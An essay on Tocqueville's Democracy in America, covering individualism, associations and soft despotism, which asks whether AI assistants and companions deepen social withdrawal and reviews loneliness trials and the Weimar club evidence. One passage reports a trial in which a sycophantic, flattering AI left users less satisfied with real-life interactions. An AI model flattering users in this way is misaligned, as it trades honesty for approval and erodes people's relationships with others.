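# Tocqueville's Democracy in America, new technology and the risk of soft despotism

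## Tocqueville's book and what he meant by democracy

*Democracy in America* is a study of American society and government by Alexis de Tocqueville (1805–1859), an aristocrat who later sat in the French parliament. It came out in Paris in two instalments, in 1835 and 1840. Tocqueville used the United States to study more generally what happens to people once nobody holds a fixed rank by birth. He thought equality frees people from inherited superiors but also loosens the ties between them, and he feared that they might then accept a mild guardian power that ran their affairs for them. Readers later called that outcome soft despotism. Scholars cite the book by volume, part and chapter, so 2.2.1 means volume 2, part 2, chapter 1.

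### The journey and the two volumes

In 1831 the French government sent Tocqueville, then 25, and his friend Gustave de Beaumont to inspect American prisons. They landed in May and sailed home the following February. According to Keane's *Why Read Tocqueville's Democracy in America?* (2015), they travelled from New York up to the Michigan frontier, spent two weeks in Canada, visited Boston and Philadelphia, then went down to New Orleans and back through Washington. The country did not impress Tocqueville at first, but by Keane's account he changed his mind during his weeks in Boston that autumn and began to speak of a democratic revolution that would reach Europe too.

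In later letters Tocqueville called the prison mission a pretext, but it took up much of the trip. An essay in The New York Review of Books counts five weeks of the first two months spent on prisons in New York alone, and calls the book's empirical basis shallow. James Bryce, the British author of a rival study of American government, had complained long before that Tocqueville reasoned a priori rather than from facts he found in America. The criticism has some merit. Goldhammer and Welch (2021), in *Tocqueville for Troubled Times*, point out that Tocqueville never attended a New England town meeting, though he described the New England town as the school of American liberty. He worked from *The Town Officer*, a handbook an acquaintance gave him at Harvard.

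In his introduction, Tocqueville claims to have checked documents and questioned well-informed people, but he also admits that an author who wants to be understood must push his ideas "to the limits of what is false and impractical". He is open about his broader aim, writing that "in America I saw more than America". The book is best read as a theory of democratic society with American illustrations, some of them second-hand.

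The two parts of *Democracy in America* differ in subject and tone. The 1835 volume deals with political society, including towns, courts, the federal Constitution and the power of the majority. It is full of detail and mostly approving. The 1840 volume deals with opinions, feelings and manners, and often goes for pages discussing "democratic peoples" in general without mentioning America. It is also gloomier. Tocqueville explains in its foreword that plenty of writers would announce the good things equality promised and few would point out its dangers, so he had concentrated on the dangers. He insisted that the two parts made a single work, but he did not offer the 1840 volume as a balanced verdict on democracy.

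American readers made the first part an instant classic but mostly neglected the second. George Pierson describes the book's later decline and revival in his foreword to Schleifer's *The Making of Tocqueville's Democracy in America* (1980). After the Civil War, its descriptions of an agrarian republic went out of date, its warnings about mass society looked mistaken in a booming country, and Bryce's *American Commonwealth* (1888) replaced it in schools and private libraries. The revival began about 1938, and after the Depression and the Second World War, readers found the neglected second part prophetic. French interest picked up again around 1970, and readers in central and eastern Europe rediscovered the book in the 1990s.

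Henry Reeve made the first English translation as the volumes appeared. George Lawrence (1966), Harvey Mansfield and Delba Winthrop (2000), Arthur Goldhammer (2004) and James Schleifer (2010) have since made new ones. Schleifer's version includes a large selection of Tocqueville's drafts and deleted passages, one of which helps a great deal in understanding what he meant by "democracy", his most ambiguous term.

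### Two meanings of "democracy"

Tocqueville uses "democracy" to mean two things. One is a form of government, the sovereignty of the people, which he describes in 1.1.4 as a society that "acts by itself and on itself", in which citizens choose those who make the laws and those who carry them out. The other is a society with equality of conditions, by which he means one without fixed inherited ranks, even if differences of wealth remain. He did not think Americans were equally rich, and he knew of no country where people loved money more. But fortunes there changed hands so quickly that families rarely kept one for two generations.

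By democracy, Tocqueville mainly means equality of conditions. He calls this a social state, which he defines in a draft as the material and intellectual condition of a people in a given period. Laws and events produce a social state, which then becomes the first cause of most of the people's laws, customs and ideas. In a passage he cut from 1.1.3, he distinguishes democracy, a society's "way of being", from popular sovereignty, a form of government, and says that democracy is "even more compatible with despotism than with liberty".

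Tocqueville argues in the published chapter that equality will sooner or later reach politics, because people who are equal in everything else will not stay unequal on that one point. But people can be made politically equal by giving rights to every citizen or to none, so those who all live under one absolute master are politically equal too. Where no one is much stronger than his neighbour, no one can resist the government alone, so liberty depends on people combining to resist it, which they may or may not do.

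Not every reader separates the senses of democracy. *Democratic Vitality*, an essay on Tocqueville and the American founding, treats popular sovereignty and equality of conditions as together making up what he meant by the word. Schleifer, who worked through the manuscripts at Yale, found that Tocqueville used it in several senses, which caused some confusion. The argument about soft despotism depends on separating these senses, because a democratic despotism would be a contradiction in terms if democracy simply meant self-government.

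### The example of inheritance

Tocqueville habitually compared an aristocratic society with a democratic one, following a single difference through both. His treatment of inheritance law in 1.1.3 shows this method at its best.

Under primogeniture the eldest son inherits the whole estate. The land passes undivided from generation to generation, preserves the family's name and memory, and keeps power in the same hands. If all the children share equally instead, the direct effect is to shrink great fortunes, but more slowly than one might expect. If a husband and wife own equal fortunes and have two children, each child ends up as rich as each parent was. With three children, about the French average at the time, each gets two thirds as much.

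The indirect effect of dividing inheritances finally destroys the great estates. Sons who know that the estate must be split cannot hope to keep the same lands, so the land no longer represents the family. Once pride and memory no longer tie an owner to his fields, he notices that other investments pay better, and he sells. The estate stays divided because smallholders earn more from each field and so charge more for it than a rich buyer wants to pay. Each owner then thinks only of his own comfort and that of his children. Nearly all the American states abolished the English inheritance rules at the Revolution. Some sixty years later, Tocqueville reports, two of New York's many great landed families were barely surviving, and the sons of the others had become businessmen, lawyers and doctors.

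This argument is appealing because every step is visible and open to dispute. Some steps are more robust than others, though Tocqueville presents the whole sequence as if it ran by itself once the legislator had started it. The step about smallholders, for instance, depends on the economics of farming in the 1830s and would fail if machinery favoured large farms, whereas the step about family pride does not depend on farming technique.

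### Why equality wins over liberty

If equality can go with freedom or with servitude, a lot depends on whether people care more about equality or freedom. Tocqueville says in 2.2.1 that democratic peoples like liberty but adore equality. He grants that the two merge in the extreme case where all citizens share equally in government, because nobody can then tyrannise over anybody else. Short of that, they are distinct, and he gives several reasons why people are more strongly drawn to equality.

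Tocqueville saw equality as the distinguishing fact of the age, whereas liberty had appeared in many ages, so people's ideas and feelings gather around equality. Equality is also harder to lose, because a people would need long effort to change its laws, habits and ideas, while "to lose political liberty, it is enough not to hold on to it". The troubles that come with liberty, such as disorder and risk to property, are immediate and plain to everyone. The harm from extreme equality appears gradually, and people have grown used to it by the time it is serious. Equality also gives everyone small pleasures every day, and "to enjoy them, you only have to be alive", whereas liberty requires effort and sacrifice and gives intense satisfaction only to some people now and then.

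Tocqueville adds a reason that applies only to continental Europe. Absolute kings had levelled ranks there long before anyone had much experience of political freedom, so people were already used to equality when they knew liberty only as an idea. He concludes that people want equality in liberty and, if they cannot have that, will take equality in slavery.

The chapter gives no example of a people making this choice, and it reads more like a deduction than a finding. The part about attention is still persuasive, because people do tend to see quick, regular gains and miss slow losses. But that reasoning would apply to any comfort whose harm comes late, so it cannot establish that equality has a hidden harm. Tocqueville needed separate arguments for that, and he offers them in his chapters on withdrawal from public life (2.2.2) and on the guardian state (2.4.6).

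### Why mores count for more than laws

The same social state could have led the Americans to despotism, and Tocqueville credits their escape to "circumstances, origin, enlightenment, and above all, mores". He uses mores (*mœurs*) to mean the habits, opinions and sentiments of a people. He contrasts America with France, where equality had also advanced, but without the change in laws, ideas and habits that would have made it useful. The French therefore had democracy "minus what must attenuate its vices".

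The two countries being compared differed in many ways. The Americans had no nobility to overthrow, and they brought English law and Puritan congregations with them. Tocqueville knew this, and in the 1840 foreword he explicitly denies that equality explains everything. So the evidence that mores were decisive is suggestive at most.

Laws still matter in this ranking, partly because they form habits that later protect institutions. Tocqueville writes in 1.1.5 that town self-government is easy to destroy until it has become part of a people's mores, which happens only after it has existed in the laws for a long time. Laws can also remain in force after the mores around them have changed. American courts had kept the English system of bail, which let a rich defendant pay and flee while a poor one waited in jail and was ruined, even though the poor, as Tocqueville saw it, made the laws in America.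 He thought the system survived because only lawyers knew the civil law well, and they had an interest in leaving it unchanged.

### Whom the analysis leaves out

Tocqueville wrote that democratic peoples "will suffer poverty, enslavement, barbarism, but they will not suffer aristocracy." Yet white Americans at the time were enforcing a hereditary rank.

Smith (1993), in *Beyond Tocqueville, Myrdal, and Hartz*, argued that analysts since Tocqueville had seen the United States as a liberal democracy shaped by free and equal conditions, and had missed the ideologies and institutions that assigned political standing by race, ethnicity and sex through most of its history. Using evidence from 1870 to 1920, he concluded that American political culture is a product of several traditions that often conflict. Cheryl Welch likewise holds that Tocqueville failed to recognise how central racial hierarchy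 was. In a 1995 exchange with Smith, Jacqueline Stevens objected that W. E. B. Du Bois and others had reached his insight long before him. She also suggested that liberalism and exclusion are more consistent than he allowed.

Other scholars find the missing account in Tocqueville's own writing. Halikias (2025) describes the dispute in *Tocqueville on Servants, Servitude, and Impersonal Domination*. Alvin Tillery, Jennie Ikuta and Trevor Latimer hold that Tocqueville's treatment of slavery and white supremacy anticipates more recent theories of racial hierarchy. Christine Henderson goes further and reads racial and gendered hierarchy as examples of majority tyranny and soft despotism, which Tocqueville feared from democracy.

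They can point to a good deal of text, most of it in the long last chapter of the 1835 volume (1.2.10). Tocqueville argues there that ancient societies could end slavery by freeing the slaves, who looked like everyone else and soon blended in. Modern slavery was tied to one race, so the stigma remained after the legal status ended. It seemed to him that prejudice against Black Americans even grew stronger where slavery was disappearing. He describes how the Southern states were driving out the Cherokees even though the Cherokees had created a written language, a settled government and a newspaper. Those states extended their laws over the Cherokees, expecting them to leave. The federal government paid for the move and promised a permanent refuge that it knew it could not guarantee. He remarks with open bitterness that the Americans did all this "calmly, legally, philanthropically". He also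 calls Native peoples savages throughout and treats their ruin as inevitable.

Allen (2014), in *An Undertow of Race Prejudice in the Current of Democratic Transformation*, asks whether race prejudice is "American" or "democratic", an accident of one country or something equality itself allows. She finds support for the second answer. People readily see and resent inequality within their own class but hardly notice it between classes, and a visible physical difference helps keep them from noticing. She also shows that Tocqueville rejected biological explanations and denounced racial determinism in letters to Arthur de Gobineau, a theorist of racial inequality.

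The disagreement about women is mostly over what Tocqueville's description means. He saw American girls as strikingly independent and American wives as confined to the home, and he admired the arrangement. Delba Winthrop reads the home in his account as a refuge from a shallow public life. Laura Janara thinks democracy gives domestic subordination a new form. Henderson sees a wife's free choice to submit as an example of coercion by public opinion.

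Tocqueville wrote a chapter on race, so he did not overlook the subject, but he can fairly be criticized for treating what he saw as a fact about America and not about democracy. He therefore never used it to qualify his general claim that equality of conditions dissolves ranks of birth. His own evidence suggests that a majority can be passionate about equality among themselves and still use their power to exclude others. Halikias limits his reading to free white men, the group to whom the ideology of equality most clearly applied, and that is a sensible rule for most of the book's general statements about "citizens" and "Americans". Whether those statements can guide thinking about another time depends on who counts as an equal then, and on whether the argument still holds for everyone else.

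Tocqueville wrote a little about technology. In his introduction, he says that firearms made commoners and nobles equal in battle, printing gave their minds the same resources, and the post brought knowledge to the poor man's door. He thought all three advanced equality. He never saw a platform that picks what each person reads, a public office that uses software to decide cases, or an AI assistant that answers, advises and acts for its user. Which of his causal claims still hold for these technologies, and which depended on the world of 1831?

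## Individualism: withdrawal into private life

Withdrawal from public life is the effect of equality that matters most to Tocqueville's argument about despotism. His word for it, *individualisme*, was so new that Henry Reeve added a note defending it to English readers, since he knew of no exact equivalent. Tocqueville defines it in 2.2.2 as "a mature and calm feeling" that leads each citizen to draw apart with his family and friends. Having made this little circle for himself, he "willingly leaves society at large to itself". Such a person may be a devoted parent and a generous friend, but he has given up any interest in the affairs he shares with strangers.

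### What individualism is not

Egoism, which Reeve translates as "egotism", is a passionate love of self that makes a person prefer himself to everything else. Tocqueville thought it an instinct as old as the world, whereas individualism belongs to democratic societies and comes from "erroneous judgment more than from depraved feelings". At first individualism saps only the virtues of public life, but in the long run, he says, it destroys the others too and turns into egoism. He gives no real reason in the chapter for that last step, and many people who ignore politics stay kind to their children all their lives. The rest of his argument doesn't depend on it, since people who are kind at home but indifferent to politics would suit a despot as well as egoists would.

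Individualism also differs from loneliness, which De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) define in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* as an unpleasant gap between the social connection people have and the connection they want. The individualist feels no such gap, because he has all the company he wants. The chapter ends by warning that democracy may shut a person up "within the solitude of his own heart", so Tocqueville seems to have expected something like loneliness eventually, but it isn't part of his definition of individualism.

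Self-display does not fit individualism either. In *Social media fosters egotism rather than individualism*, Carrigan uses Tocqueville's distinction between egoism and individualism to argue that worrying about how one appears to others online belongs with egoism. That seems right, because self-display needs an audience, which the individualist does not want.

Independence of mind is closer to individualism. In 2.1.1 Tocqueville describes the American habit of relying on one's own reason rather than anyone else's word. He treats this as a matter of opinions and individualism as a matter of feelings, and someone who thinks independently can still take part in public life, for example by chairing a school board. But both grow from equality, which leaves no one whose judgement is plainly better than everyone else's. Ballingall (2019), in *Working at the Same Time to Animate and to Restrain*,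 argues that the wish for complete independence defeats itself, because people who refuse all guidance find that they can't manage alone and end up obeying a power they never accepted. He attributes this more to complacency than to timidity.

### Four people

A person whose only social activity online is a busy family chat is the clearest individualist of the four considered here, though nobody would worry about her. She talks all day to people she loves and takes no part in anything beyond them, which is almost exactly what Tocqueville described.

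A man with thousands of followers and no civic ties is a harder case, because courting the approval of strangers every day is the opposite of calm withdrawal. Tocqueville counted on the desire for public esteem to draw people out of themselves, since a candidate who needs his neighbours' votes has to hide his pride and make himself useful to them. But this man and his followers have no common business to settle. He may be an egoist, or just an entertainer, but he contributes as little to his town as the woman in the family chat does.

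Tocqueville had no category for company that doesn't come from another person, such as an AI companion, a chatbot designed for friendship or romance. Someone who spends her evenings with one is not an individualist in his sense if she also sits on the parish council. If the companion has replaced her friends and family as well as her public life, she has withdrawn further than his definition describes, because she no longer has even the small circle that his individualist keeps.

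A man who campaigns only online isn't an individualist, however many hours he sits alone at a screen, because he is trying to change something he shares with strangers. Whether campaigning online teaches him to act with other people is a question about associations. We would misclassify all four of these people if we judged them by their hours of solitude and number of contacts.

### How equality separates people

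Tocqueville describes aristocracy as holding people together through inequality. Inherited land and rank tied a man to his ancestors and descendants. Rank also tied him to his contemporaries, because he needed the protection of a patron above him and could claim the help of people below him. These ties linked everyone, from the peasant to the king, in one chain. People in such societies had only a faint idea of humanity in general, but they often made sacrifices for particular people.

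Tocqueville argues that equality breaks the ties between people. Generations lose their connection as families rise and fall, and classes mix until their members become strangers to one another. Meanwhile, more and more people have enough schooling and property to meet their own needs, but not enough to have much influence over others. "They owe nothing to any man, they expect nothing from any man", and they come to believe that their whole future is in their own hands, so they withdraw into private life.

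Their withdrawal suits a despot. According to 2.2.4, he can rule without his subjects' love or help as long as they don't love each other or want to govern themselves. He therefore calls people good citizens if they care only for themselves, and troublemakers if they join forces for the public good. Equality has already placed people "side by side, unconnected by any common tie", and despotism keeps them apart.

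Individualism rests on a false belief in self-sufficiency. Equal citizens can feed and house their families without a patron, so they think they don't need other people. But Tocqueville insists in 2.2.5 that they are individually weak and can do hardly anything alone. This is why he calls individualism an error of judgement and thinks experience could correct it.

Equality alone makes people indifferent to each other, and a revolution worsens the separation by making them avoid each other. When an aristocracy has just fallen, its former members see their new equals as oppressors, while those who have risen keep away from their old superiors out of triumph and fear. In Tocqueville's view, the Americans were lucky to be "born equal, instead of becoming so". This point in 2.2.3 is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that individualism threatens to grow as equality does. If people are most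 inclined to live apart just after a revolution, isolation might well ease as the revolution recedes, even while equality grows. He could answer that the hostility fades while the indifference keeps growing, but he had little beyond France and America to test this against.

The Americans are a bigger difficulty for his theory, because they were the most democratic people Tocqueville knew and yet, by his own account, they weren't withdrawn. He says they had overcome individualism through free institutions, especially local ones. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because whenever people don't withdraw, one can say that something held the tendency back.

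### Restlessness amid plenty

Tocqueville's individualists are calm about public affairs but restless about their own. He writes in 2.2.13 that poor and often oppressed people in forgotten corners of Europe usually looked cheerful, while free and prosperous Americans seemed "serious and almost sad even in their pleasures". An American would build a house for his old age and sell it before the roof was on. If he had a few days' holiday, he would travel fifteen hundred miles "to shake off his happiness".

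Part of the explanation is that life is short and the possible comforts are endless, so anyone who lives for comfort is always afraid of missing something better. Equality adds to the strain. Opening every career to everyone raises people's hopes, but the resulting competition disappoints them. Equality also makes small differences hurt, because the slightest advantage stands out when nearly everyone is equal. The desire for equality therefore grows as equality does and can never be satisfied.

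Tocqueville's point about small differences still holds, and it extends easily to a social media feed that constantly shows people others doing slightly better than they are. His evidence for the American mood is weaker, consisting of his impression of people's faces and a report that insanity was more common in America than anywhere else.

Restlessness leads to withdrawal mainly by using up people's time. In 2.2.14 Tocqueville describes citizens so anxious to get rich that they find political duties a nuisance and have no time to vote or attend meetings. They believe they are looking after their interests, but they neglect "their chief business, which is to remain their own masters", and they will give up their freedom at the first sign of disorder. Yet the same energy can go into public life. The restless American of 2.2.13, if his business leaves him any leisure, "instantly plunges into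 the vortex of politics". Whether he withdraws or takes part depends a good deal on what he thinks his interests include.

### Self-interest rightly understood

Tocqueville reports in 2.2.8 that American moralists had stopped telling people that sacrifice was noble and instead told them it was in their own interest, because a person who gives up some of his time and money for the common good protects the rest. He calls this doctrine self-interest rightly understood and describes it as "clear and sure", though not lofty. It requires small daily acts of self-denial rather than heroism, and these acts gradually form habits of moderation, foresight and self-command. He admits that the doctrine might keep a few people from rising far above the ordinary level, but he thinks it saves many more from sinking below it. Americans were so fond of it that they used it to explain even their acts of plain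 generosity.

The doctrine counters individualism by addressing the individualist's mistaken belief that he needs nobody. It gives him reasons, based on his own advantage, to see that he needs other people.

Ballingall objects that private interest and public purpose often diverge, and that well-informed citizens will be the quickest to notice when they do. Someone who correctly judges that attending a meeting won't change the result has a good selfish reason to stay at home. Tocqueville's best reply is in 2.2.4, where he says that people attend to public interests "first by necessity, afterwards by choice". They start because they calculate that they need to, and continue out of habit. But if people can get what they want without dealing with their neighbours, that necessity is missing, and the doctrine gives them much less reason to start.

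### Does digital technology deepen individualism?

That is the best reason to suspect phones, feeds and AI assistants, which remove many occasions for needing other people. Set out in full, the claim that they deepen individualism has three premises:

1. Digital tools take over help and company that people used to get from each other.
2. People who rely on the tools for these things see less of other people as a result.
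3. People who see less of others also withdraw from public affairs.

There is decent evidence that people get from AI some of the help and company they would otherwise get from each other. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, though only 4% did so daily. Practical help is a much more common use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the others for one day. Most had used ChatGPT mainly to get things done. Without it, some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. In 7.7% of the written answers, people explicitly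 mentioned turning to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI.

Tocqueville thought people earned their neighbours' affection through "a long succession of little services rendered". An assistant that answers every small question, including those about recipes, makes many of those services unnecessary.

The same experiment offers the best evidence that people see less of others as a result. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people in the sample differ) and increased their in-person interactions by almost a fifth of one. They were still less lonely two weeks after the ban ended, and they hadn't worked any less. These effects are small, and the average rise in daily time spent socialising was too uncertain to establish, although the gap between the groups widened over the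 fortnight. Zhao and colleagues also recruited only people willing to quit for $40 a week, and about a quarter of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Participants may also have made a point of calling friends because they had just been paid to give up the tool.

The trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab is weaker evidence on this question. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did socialising with real people, but no group went without the chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. Those who used it most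 each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it. But the researchers didn't randomise how long people talked, so lonely people may have talked more.

AI companions sometimes ease loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues found that a session with one helped about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a separate week-long experiment, the companion kept reducing loneliness. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a six-week study in which students assigned a wellness companion reported better well-being than students without one.

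Other trials have been less encouraging. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment there with 296 first-term students. Every day for two weeks, they texted a fellow student they didn't know, chatted with a supportive bot or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by around nine per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The bot improved students' mood but did no more for loneliness than the journal. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the work, suspects that students who chatted with the bot missed the chance to give something back. That explanation fits Tocqueville's emphasis on mutual need.

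Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, points out that companions might still help more isolated people, such as the elderly. The pooled trials in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* can't yet show whether companions do. The loneliness analysis covers three experiments with 190 people, and its estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be a large benefit or a large harm.

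Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to chat with the companion Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. They found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. After one week and again after two, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company than the word-game group, which does not suggest withdrawal.

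An AI's design affects how people feel about it more than how much time they spend with others. In a four-week trial with their 2,028 participants, Kirk and colleagues compared AI models tuned to seek a relationship with models tuned to avoid one. The relationship-seeking models made people more attached to the AI but had no detectable effect on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those who discussed personal matters with a flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real-life interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with a neutral one, though they spent just as much time with other people. The difference is small, but it means they got less satisfaction from others, and the citizens Tocqueville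 described also began to withdraw by expecting less of each other.

Harm might take longer than a month to appear. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion platform Character.AI and followed up with 439 of them about a year later. Heavier engagement was associated with less in-person time with people and lower well-being. But the study measured later engagement and in-person contact in the same survey, so it can't show which came first. The experiments suggest that a few minutes a day with a companion has little effect on most people's social contact within a month, and that giving up an assistant they already rely on may slightly increase that contact.

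Time diaries show a larger change. The US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory on loneliness reports that Americans spent an average of 285 minutes a day alone in 2003, 309 in 2019 and 333 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so it explains none of that rise. Phones and social media feeds might explain some of it, but so might an ageing population or more people living alone. Time alone is also a poor measure of individualism, because someone can draft a petition alone or ignore the town's affairs while surrounded by family.

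None of these trials tested the premise about public affairs. Their main outcomes were loneliness, mood, well-being, dependence on AI and contact with other people, and didn't include voting, going to meetings or helping to run anything. Kirk and colleagues had some participants discuss British policy debates with the AI, but they report effects on feelings and beliefs, not on what anyone did about the policies. Their study and the one by Zhao and colleagues both used versions of a standard questionnaire about support from relatives and friends, on which the woman in the family chat would score very well. The closest thing to a civic question is Guingrich and Graziano's item on belonging in one's community, which also measures a feeling.

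AI companions may not encourage the individualism Tocqueville described, and could even reduce it. His individualist leaves public life to spend time with family and friends. If AI companions reduced that time, they would do a different kind of harm, and some lonely people might join a party or a cause to find company. A deactivation trial could test this cheaply by asking people who had given up their assistants how many neighbours they had helped and how many meetings they had attended, although two weeks may be too short for people to get involved in local politics.

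## Associations: how citizens learn to act together, and whether online groups teach it

Meetings matter in Tocqueville's theory because people learn at them how to act together. He thought the Americans had overcome individualism with free institutions. The one they used most freely was the association, a body that citizens form and run themselves for a common purpose. Their number and variety amazed him. In 2.2.5 he lists associations for holding entertainments, building inns, distributing books and sending missionaries to the other side of the world. He wrote that where the government would lead a new undertaking in France, or a man of rank in England, an association was sure to lead it in the United States.

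### What an association does

Associations most obviously give weak people power. A great nobleman could carry out large projects alone because he could command his dependants, and Tocqueville calls him the head of "a permanent and compulsory association". Equal citizens can't command anyone, so they are helpless unless they learn to help each other voluntarily. When Tocqueville first heard that 100,000 Americans had publicly sworn off spirits, he thought it was a joke and wondered why they didn't just drink water at home. He later understood that they were setting an example, much as a nobleman might dress plainly to discourage luxury. In France, he guessed, each of them would have written separately to ask the government to watch the taverns.

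Equality makes associations more necessary but also harder to form. A few nobles can get to know each other and settle terms quickly, and each brings a good deal of strength. An association of ordinary people has to be large to have any power, so most of its members start as strangers and need something like a newspaper to find each other. Keeping them together takes skill, so Tocqueville calls association an art, which he thinks people learn by practising. Members discover how a large group keeps order and moves towards one aim, and they learn to "surrender their own will to that of all the rest", which often means continuing to attend after losing a vote.

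Associations also change what their members care about. Tocqueville says that "the heart is enlarged" only when people influence one another, and that equality leaves them few natural occasions to do so, so associations have to create those occasions artificially. This is the effect of associations that counters individualism most directly, but he offers less argument for it than for the others, stating it only as a general truth about human beings.

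An association doesn't always give its members power, training and fellow feeling together. Someone who sends money to a national lobby adds to its power without learning how to run anything, and the members of a choir may grow fond of each other without gaining any influence. Tocqueville had little reason to separate the three, because in the 1830s people who wanted joint power usually had to organise themselves to get it. Software has made it much easier to have the power without the training, so an online group with a million members may be very effective and still give none of them any practice in deciding things together.

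Many of Tocqueville's countrymen wanted to make up for the weakness of individuals by making the government more active. He replies that no government could manage the countless small undertakings that Americans carried out every day. He also predicts a spiral in which people forget how to act together as the government takes the place of associations, and so need the government to do even more. Sweden and Denmark don't fit this prediction easily, since they have large welfare states and also some of the highest rates of club membership in the world. The spiral may depend on what the government takes over, because paying pensions doesn't stop anyone from running a sports club.

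### How civil and political associations strengthen each other

Tocqueville distinguishes political associations from civil ones. People form political associations to promote a principle, win office or resist those in power. Civil associations include trading companies, churches and charities. In 2.2.7 he argues that each kind makes the other easier to form. People who have often managed small affairs together find it easier to manage large ones, so civil associations prepare them for politics.

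Tocqueville was more interested in how political associations prepare people for civil ones than in the reverse. In private business a person can imagine that he needs nobody, but in politics he obviously can't win alone. Politics also brings together crowds of people whom no commercial interest would unite, and they see what they can do in large numbers. A beginner who joins a trading company may lose his savings while he learns how partnerships work, but he can usually join a political association without risking any money. Tocqueville therefore calls political associations "large free schools", where people learn skills that they then use in civil life.

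Tocqueville concludes that governments are wrong to encourage civil associations as a harmless distraction while suppressing political ones. If people may meet only for approved purposes, they come to see any meeting as odd and slightly risky, and they stop thinking of it as a way to get things done. He grants that a nation may sometimes have to restrict political association to keep order, but he compares this to cutting off a man's arm to save his life, after which nobody should expect him to be as dexterous as before.

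The evidence in the chapter is thin. Tocqueville observes that the one country with unlimited freedom of political association also had the most civil associations, and that countries which banned political associations had few civil ones. He thinks this can hardly be an accident, but the United States differed from France in many other ways. Later research gives him some support. Schneider's *Governable Spaces* (2024), a book about democracy in online life, cites studies in which people who took part in local democratic activities became more likely to get involved in government. It also gives the example of the Chartists, English factory workers who demanded the vote in the nineteenth century. Some of them set up cooperative shops in which every customer had a vote, partly to practise and prove the skills that their opponents thought they lacked.

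### Two accounts of American decline

Americans have for some time been leaving the associations that could teach them to act together. The political scientist Robert Putnam argued in *Bowling Alone* (2000) that civic engagement and trust in the United States had been falling since the 1960s, and faster in the 1990s. He partly blamed television and other home entertainment, which took up the evenings people used to spend at clubs and on committees. Applebaum and Pomerantsev add in *How to Put Out Democracy's Dumpster Fire* (2021) that most Americans now have little experience of the local self-government that Tocqueville admired, and some have little experience of associations either.

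Theda Skocpol's *Diminished Democracy* (2003) focuses more on how the organisations themselves changed. The great American associations of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries were national federations with thousands of local chapters, where people of different classes met, elected officers and sent delegates to state and national conventions. From the 1960s, professionally run advocacy groups took over much of their political role. These groups had expert staff in Washington and raised money by post, so they did not much need members who held meetings.

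The two accounts are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Putnam's account implies that people need a reason to leave the house. On Skocpol's account, some of those who did would find that the groups they joined gave them nothing to decide. Her account fits online groups better, because a campaign that collects a million signatures by email, like a Washington lobby, has supporters who don't make its decisions.

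### The Weimar objection

Germany had a great many clubs in the 1920s, but its democracy, the Weimar Republic, still collapsed. In 1997 the political scientist Sheri Berman argued that the Nazis had exploited the country's dense network of associations. *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) tested this idea by comparing the number of clubs and associations in 229 towns and cities with records of who joined the Nazi Party.

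The Nazi Party grew faster in towns with more clubs. From 1925 to January 1933, it gained about 35 new members per thousand inhabitants in towns where the density of clubs was above the median, and about 28 in the others. An increase of one standard deviation in club density was associated with at least 15% faster entry into the party. This was true of chess clubs, hiking clubs and animal breeders' societies as well as military associations. In the 1928 election, the party averaged 3.4% of the vote across the towns studied, and an increase of one standard deviation in club density was associated with a vote share almost one percentage point higher.

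Satyanath and colleagues have a good answer to the objection that towns with more clubs may already have leaned towards Nazism. Towns that sent delegates to the Democratic Congresses of 1848, left-wing gatherings that made early declarations of universal human rights in Germany, still had more clubs in the 1920s. A local tradition dating from those congresses is unlikely to have made people favour Nazism. Existing party members also recruited new ones more successfully in towns with more clubs, as one would expect if clubs were spreading the message. However, when the comparison is only between towns in the same German state, the estimated link falls by about half and is only marginally significant.

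These findings count against the view, held by Hannah Arendt among others, that dictators draw their followers from isolated people who have lost their social ties. They also count against reading Tocqueville to mean that clubs protect democracy by themselves. He claimed that associations give people power and teach them to use it together, both of which were useful to the Nazis. He saw the danger, and called unlimited political association "the last degree of liberty which a people is fit for".

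Defenders of associations reply that the effect depends on political institutions, and the German data support them. Satyanath and colleagues ranked the German states by political stability, based on how long the same government or party stayed in office and how much of the time democratic parties governed. In the less stable states outside Prussia, clubs and Nazi membership were strongly linked. In the more stable ones there was no link, and within Prussia, which had a stable democratic government until 1932, the link was weak and might have been due to chance. Prussia's parliament could not bring down a government without forming a new one at the same time, and the state banned many extremist rallies. The comparison outside Prussia rests on only about a hundred towns, and stable states may have differed in other ways. But votes for democratic parties didn't predict which states were stable,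 so the result doesn't simply reflect stronger support for democracy in the stable states.

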